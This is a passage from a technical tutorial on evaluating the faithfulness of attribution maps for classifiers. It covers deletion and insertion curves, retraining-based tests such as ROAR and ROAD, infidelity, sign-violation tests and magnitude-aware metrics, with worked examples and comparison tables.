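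The result of the direction check depends on the network. An ordinary classifier may discard the third input before the last layer, so changing that input doesn't change the features and the cosine can still be 1. An invertible network has to preserve every input, so the change appears in the residual. If the features are the inputs themselves, the cosine between the feature change and w = (2, 1, 0) is 0.41.

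Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried keeping negative values, setting them to zero and taking their absolute values. In ranking necessary inputs above irrelevant ones, Integrated Gradients and Deconvolution did best with absolute values, Grad-CAM with unchanged values, and DeepLIFT with negative values set to zero. A map may therefore fail the logit check because its signs are a poor guide to changing the image, but still be useful for locating important inputs through the size of its values.

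### The weaknesses and the two checks

The table assumes a small step and raw attribution values.

| Weakness | Does the logit check reveal it? | Does the direction check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The map doesn't depend on the last layer's weights | If repeated with random last-layer weights | If repeated with random last-layer weights |
| The network learned random labels | No | No |
| The map is the same for every class | With maps for two classes and the difference between their logits, unless the maps have opposite signs | With the difference between the weight vectors, under the same condition |
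| The map is mostly a copy of the image | Only by comparison with adding the image itself | Only by comparison with adding the image itself |
| The map changes when the input encoding shifts | If repeated with a second encoding | If repeated with a second encoding |
| The gradient includes a function common to all logits | Not with a single logit; the difference between logits removes the problem | Not with a single weight vector; the difference between weight vectors removes the problem |
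| The map highlights places where the feature is absent | No, and it can favour such maps | No, and it can favour such maps |
| Irrelevant inputs receive high values | If the tester compares the size of the predicted and actual rise | Usually with an invertible network, but not always with an ordinary one |

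## Other checks to run and what each adds

The logit and direction checks make only small changes to an image, so they show little about what would happen if a whole object disappeared. People who look at a heatmap often want to know this, for example whether the classifier would still recognise a bird without the highlighted pixels. Several other checks use larger changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

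Deletion blacks out pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and insertion restores them in the same order to a blank or blurred image. Both tests average the class score over all the steps, which approximates the area under the score curve. A good map gives a low average in deletion, because the highlighted pixels are needed for a high score, and a high average in insertion, because those pixels are enough to produce one.

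Suppose an image has four white pixels and the score is

s = 0.6 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃ + 0.2x₄

Either pixel 1 or pixel 2 is enough for the first 0.6. Map A, (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), splits that 0.6 equally between them. Map B, (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.2), assigns it all to pixel 1, so pixel 2 comes last in its ranking.

| Pixels changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
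| Map B, insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Map A, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Map B, deletion | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 |

Map B does better on insertion because it doesn't use a step on a pixel that adds nothing. Map A does better on deletion because the score falls sharply only when both interchangeable pixels are gone. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, so this effect may partly explain why the two tests ranked methods in nearly opposite orders in the EvalAttAI experiments.

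Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible for three common measures: infidelity and two that resemble a single step of deletion and insertion. They argue that the measures are based on different interpretations of the map, so better measurement wouldn't make them agree.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

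The main source of error in both tests is that masking produces images unlike any in the classifier's training data. If confidence falls when black patches cover a bird's head, the classifier may have relied on the head, or the patches themselves may have caused the drop.

Retraining is the best-known remedy. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced, the tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels removed, a large fall in accuracy suggests that those pixels held information missing from the rest of the image.

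Retraining takes a lot of computation, since comparing six methods at five levels of removal requires 30 training runs before any repeats. The new networks may also rely on different pixels from the original one, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. Once a bird's beak is removed, for example, a new network may use the feet and remain accurate, even though the map correctly marked the beak as important to the original network.

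The shape of the gaps can also reveal the image's class. If a map highlights the strokes of a handwritten 3, removing them leaves a gap in the shape of a 3, which the new network can learn to recognise. A good map could therefore score badly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed area strongly affects results. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to detect and needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) describes ROAD's method of filling gaps as noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise.

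ROAD doesn't remove the problem entirely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports an experiment that blurred the maps, or replaced each value with the largest one nearby, before scoring them. Neither operation uses the model, so they can't add information about it. Yet both lowered the average accuracy under ROAD in most comparisons, which normally counts as a better score. One likely reason is that smoother maps lead to the removal of compact patches, which are harder to fill in than a single missing pixel, whose colour can largely be inferred from its neighbours.

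### How the choice of masking changes the verdict

Hsieh and colleagues compared filling masked features with zeros, with interpolation based on ROAD, and with values from an adversarial version of the input. They used images, audio and EEG recordings of brain activity, masking features from both the top and the bottom of each ranking. The table shows which attribution method came out as most faithful.

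| Data | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad-CAM++ |
| Audio waveforms | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute gradient |
| Audio spectrograms | SmoothGrad | Gradient | Absolute SmoothGrad |
| EEG, by electrode | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Squared SmoothGrad |
| EEG, over time | Integrated Gradients | Absolute gradient×input | Squared SmoothGrad |
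| EEG, by frequency | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | Gradient |

The method that ranked best with adversarial values was never the one that ranked best with zeros or interpolation. On spectrograms, the two methods that ranked best with zeros and with interpolation were among the worst with adversarial values.

Hsieh and colleagues scored random maps to find out which kind of masking to trust. Masking from the top of a random ranking should do as much damage as masking from the bottom, and the difference was generally closest to zero with adversarial values. They also measured how closely the two masking orders agreed when ranking attribution methods. Adversarial values gave the best agreement in 30 of 48 configurations, but in only 5 of the 9 image configurations. Interpolation was best in the other 4.

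Adversarial values have their own bias, however, toward methods that rank pixels by absolute gradient. A one-step attack moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. Copying a set of pixels from the attacked image therefore raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients at those pixels, so the best possible ranking is by the absolute gradient of the loss. This only approximates the tests by Hsieh and colleagues, which used ten steps and fairly strong attacks, but an absolute or squared gradient method did best in four of the six rows.

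In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found similar effects in language models. They kept the 20% of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest attributions and either deleted the others or replaced them with text from other examples. They compared each selection with 50 random ones of the same size. The win rate is the share of those 50 that the selection beat.

When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention maps had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Gradient maps stayed between 83% and 84%, so switching from deletion to replacement reversed the ranking. On long film reviews, replacement raised the attention maps' win rate from 71.3% to 91.8%. Differences this large are unusual, as the median difference between deletion and replacement was 1.7 percentage points over 21 comparisons of attention maps on short texts.

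With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random selection. Many of the 18 may have been close to chance, since only 2 had a win rate below 40%. The problem is visible only in the comparison with random selection, because a raw score of 0.6 looks neither good nor bad by itself. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both kinds of masking and treating the difference between them as a measure of uncertainty.

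### Reaching the output by a different internal route

A partly masked image can get a high score through features that the classifier didn't use for the original photograph. Suppose the last layer has two features with weights (1, 1), and the photograph has the features (3, 0). One masked image has the features (3, 0) and another has (0, 3). Both receive a logit of 3, but the second gets it from a feature that was 0 in the photograph. Measured from a blank image with the features (0, 0), both changes lie at 45 degrees to the weight vector, so the direction check doesn't distinguish them either. Switching off the first feature does distinguish them, because the logit of the first masked image falls to 0 while that of the second stays at 3.

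*Beyond Output Faithfulness* applies this idea to maps optimised for insertion. The optimiser adjusts five nested masks, each keeping a fixed share of the image, to raise the class's logit, and the average of the masks is the map. The researchers then found the channels (groups of features that respond to the same pattern) that supported the prediction for the original photograph. They switched off the most influential channel, then the next, until the class probability fell below half its original value. With these channels off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

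ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with them on

A value near 1 means the insertion score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction. The results come from 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network.

| | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, optimised map | 0.729 | 0.849 |
| Insertion score, best existing method | 0.487 | 0.566 |
| ρ, optimised map | 0.793 | 0.822 |
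| ρ, eight existing methods | 0.357 to 0.418 | 0.382 to 0.457 |

The optimised maps had easily the best insertion scores, but they kept about 80% of their score when the channels that mattered for the photograph were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels changed almost nothing (ρ was about 0.995). With masks optimised for an all-black image, the network still recognised the requested class at least 94% of the time, so the masks themselves must have created the pattern it responded to.

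The result is a strong reason not to optimise maps for insertion, but it isn't evidence that existing maps have the same fault, since nobody optimised them for it. Checking the deletion scores would also have raised suspicion, because the optimised maps had the worst ones on ImageNet. Adding a filter that blocked optimisation steps that moved away from the photograph's own activations reduced ρ to 0.360 and 0.422. It also reduced the insertion scores to 0.512 and 0.590, which were still above those of the existing methods.

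The main source of error in ρ is how the tester switches channels off. Setting them to zero can create unnatural internal states, and replacing them with averages can give ratios above 1. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masks image patches gave the optimised map a ρ of 0.453, slightly below the 0.467 for an established method. The test therefore didn't expose the fault in that case.

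### Infidelity

Infidelity tests whether a map predicts the size of the change in the output for many different edits. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared error of those predictions:

INFD = E[(I·h − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here h is the map, I is a perturbation that the tester subtracts from the image, and E is the average over the chosen perturbations. A perfect map has an infidelity of 0.

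The stricter version of the logit check, which compares the predicted and actual rise, uses a single perturbation. Its edit x + εh corresponds to I = −εh, which gives

INFD = (f(x + εh) − f(x) − ε‖h‖²)²

The prediction error is zero when the logit rises exactly as the map predicts. But the edit follows the map, so the test can miss pixels that the map wrongly omits. Suppose the gradient of a linear classifier is (2, 1) and the map is (2, 0). Adding ε times the map to the image gives a predicted and actual rise of 4ε, so the map passes even though it gives the second pixel no weight. Changing only the second pixel by 0.1 exposes the error, because the map predicts no change but the logit changes by 0.1.

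For example, let f(x) = 4x₁x₂ and let the image be (1, 0.5), so the logit is 2. The gradient is (2, 4). Before multiplying by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a black image to this one, which gives (1, 2). The perturbations black out pixel 1, pixel 2 or both, with equal probability.

| Blacked out | Actual fall | Predicted by gradient | Predicted by average gradient |
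|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Infidelity | | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The average gradient does better here. But if the perturbations darken the same pixels by only 0.01, the gradient's infidelity is several thousand times smaller than the average gradient's.

One map is twice the other, so their heatmaps would look identical and their deletion and insertion curves would be the same. When a map's scale is arbitrary, the tester can first multiply the map by the factor that gives the lowest infidelity. Here, both maps become (1.33, 2.67), with an infidelity of 0.44. No map can do better on these three perturbations, because blacking out both pixels lowers the model's score no more than blacking out one, while a map always predicts that the drop for both is the sum of the drops for each.

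The choice of perturbations is the main source of error because it largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to single pixels favour the gradient, and that removing one pixel at a time favours occlusion, which measures the effect of those removals. A suitable distribution over groups of pixels favours Shapley values. If the only perturbation replaces the whole image with the baseline, any map whose contributions add up to the change in output has zero infidelity.

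A method with low infidelity can still have other faults. When Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, better than the gradient (0.25) and Integrated Gradients (0.24). But its maps can stay the same when the network's last layer is randomised, so a randomisation check is still necessary.

One experiment tested whether maps with low infidelity help people tell what a classifier relies on. Sixteen participants saw maps for two classifiers, one relying on a picture and the other on its caption, and had to identify which classifier was which. They were right 88% of the time with maps optimised for infidelity and about half the time with three other kinds of map. But the optimised maps used perturbations that removed either the left or the right half of the image, and one half held the picture while the other held the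 caption. These maps were therefore designed for the distinction the participants had to make, and may do less well when nobody knows in advance which regions to compare.

### Checking the sign of the largest attribution

A positive contribution should mean that removing the input lowers the classifier's confidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check this for the input with the largest absolute attribution. If a is that attribution and ΔC is the fall in confidence after replacing the input, a violation occurs when

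a · ΔC < 0

The violation ratio is the share of examples where this happens. Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on text and on questions about images, averaging over three kinds of replacement. Raw attention weights had a violation ratio of 40% on one set of image questions, and multiplying them by their gradients reduced it to 6%. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark evidence against a prediction. For Integrated Gradients, the ratio ranged from 4% on one model to 23% on another.

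Four common measures, including two based on deletion and insertion, gave similar scores to examples with and without violations. They average over many inputs, which can hide an error in the most prominent one. The violation test, by contrast, checks only one input and counts a tiny change in confidence the same as a huge one. Liu and colleagues applied it to words and image regions. In a photograph, removing one pixel usually changes the confidence so little that the sign of the change is mostly noise, so the tester should remove regions instead.

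The violation test checks contributions, so a correct gradient can fail it. Take the earlier classifier f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ and the input (−1, 6), where the gradient×input map (−2, 3) failed the logit check. This map is largest at the second input, and setting that input to zero lowers the logit by 3, so the map passes the violation test. The gradient (2, 0.5) is largest at the first input, and setting that input to zero raises the logit by 2, so the gradient fails. The gradient is still correct, because changing the first input from −1 to zero increases it, and a positive gradient means that an increase raises the logit.

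### Using the size of attributions

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that adding the same constant to every pixel therefore leaves the scores unchanged, even if it fills an empty background with positive values. They add a penalty for a mismatch between two curves. One shows the class score after each step, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other shows what share of the map's total absolute value the tester has used so far. For insertion,

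score = average class score − average gap between the curves

On a photograph of a warplane, a noisy version of Integrated Gradients had a higher insertion score than Guided Backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975). It also had a higher penalty (0.183 against 0.067), and subtracting the penalties left it with the lower final score, 0.809 against 0.908.

Walker and colleagues consider this order correct because the noise lies on unimportant pixels. But a classifier can be sensitive to patterns that look like noise, and a clean map can depend too little on the model. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, their measure ranked three methods more consistently than ordinary insertion did (reliability 0.634 versus 0.479). This is less reassuring because Guided Backpropagation consistently came first.

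Using the penalty also means assuming that the score should grow in proportion to the attributions. In the four-pixel example, the insertion penalty is 0.06 for map A, because it divides the credit between two interchangeable pixels, and zero for map B. The deletion penalty is 0.06 for map A and 0.36 for map B. Walker and colleagues suggest reporting the difference between the insertion and deletion scores as well, which is sensible here because either score alone would be misleading.

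Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, cite the violation test and develop a version that accounts for the size of the differences in attribution. They sort the pixels by attribution into equal-sized groups and replace one group at a time with the image's average value. In every pair of groups, replacing the one with the higher total attribution should reduce confidence more. If it does, they add the difference between the two totals to the score, and otherwise they subtract it. They then divide the score by the sum of all the differences.

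Suppose three groups have total attributions of 5, 3 and 1, and replacing them lowers confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The pairs contribute +2, +4 and −2, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Random maps scored close to zero in the experiments, as they should, but several older measures rated them as highly as some established methods. Integrated Gradients was best on three of the older measures, which remove the most important pixels first, and worst on the one that removes the least important first.

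The number of groups is arbitrary and can change the result. On ImageNet, the method ATTCAT ranked sixth of ten with 5 groups but second with 20.

The two measures from 2024 differ in what counts as an error, and neither replaces the violation test. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't affect Wu and colleagues' score, because the constant cancels out of the differences. Walker and colleagues designed their measure to detect the added constant, but the measure uses absolute values, so reversing every sign doesn't change the result.

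Later work has not settled the matter. Shanklin and colleagues (2026) analyse eight measures, but not these three. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* and Hsieh and colleagues still use curves based only on order, but Hsieh and colleagues also show that signs matter in ranking. When they masked audio waveforms and EEG signals from the bottom of some signed rankings, accuracy fell quickly, probably because important inputs with strongly negative values were at the bottom. A tester who ranks a signed map should therefore try both signed and absolute values.

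### Choosing checks and reporting disagreements

The choice should start with the claim someone wants to make from the map. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a refused loan. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter giving the two main reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. Shapley values suit a letter meant to divide responsibility for the refusal, but they could mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change.

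For attribution maps, the table matches each check to the kind of map it suits.

| Check | Suitable maps | What the tester needs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit check | Sensitivity | The classifier's outputs | Steps that are too large |
| Direction check | Sensitivity | Features and weight vector; an invertible network for the reference image | Scaling of the features |
| Infidelity, small perturbations | Sensitivity | Outputs | Choice of perturbations |
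| Infidelity, pixels moved to the baseline | Contribution | Outputs | Choice of baseline and groups |
| Deletion and insertion | Contribution, or any map used as a ranking | Outputs | Unfamiliar images |
| Retraining | Any map used as a ranking | Training data and many new networks | New networks using other pixels |
| Internal route (ρ) | Any map with a high insertion score | Access to internal channels | Method of switching channels off |
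| Violation test | Signed contribution | Outputs | Reliance on one input |
| Size-based measures | Contribution | Outputs | Interchangeable pixels; number of groups |

For a sensitivity map, a reasonable minimum is the logit check, infidelity with small perturbations in many directions, and a randomisation check. The direction check is worth adding if the tester can measure the features. For a contribution map, infidelity should use the map's own baseline and take the sum of the attributions over the replaced pixels as the prediction. The violation test, deletion and insertion then check the signs and rankings. Retraining is worth the effort mainly when the question is which pixels carry information about the class, regardless of which network uses them.

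The tester should choose the baseline, step sizes and masking before seeing any scores, because there are enough options to make almost any method score best. Every check should also include random maps and maps from other images. Deletion and insertion tests need at least two kinds of masking.

If deletion and insertion disagree, the tester can repeat them with a second kind of masking. If the disagreement disappears, it probably arose because the first masked images were unfamiliar to the classifier. If it remains, the highlighted pixels may be interchangeable with others in the image, which the tester can check by removing each group separately and then both together. The tester might then report that the highlighted pixels are enough for the prediction but not necessary for it.

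If the verdict depends on how the image is masked, the result should be given as a range. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* proposes the Meta-Rank benchmark, which evaluates methods across many settings. The benchmark helps in choosing a method in general, but a method can rank well on average even when a particular map failed the one check that mattered for its use. Any average should therefore appear with the individual scores, the scores of the random maps, and the exact settings.
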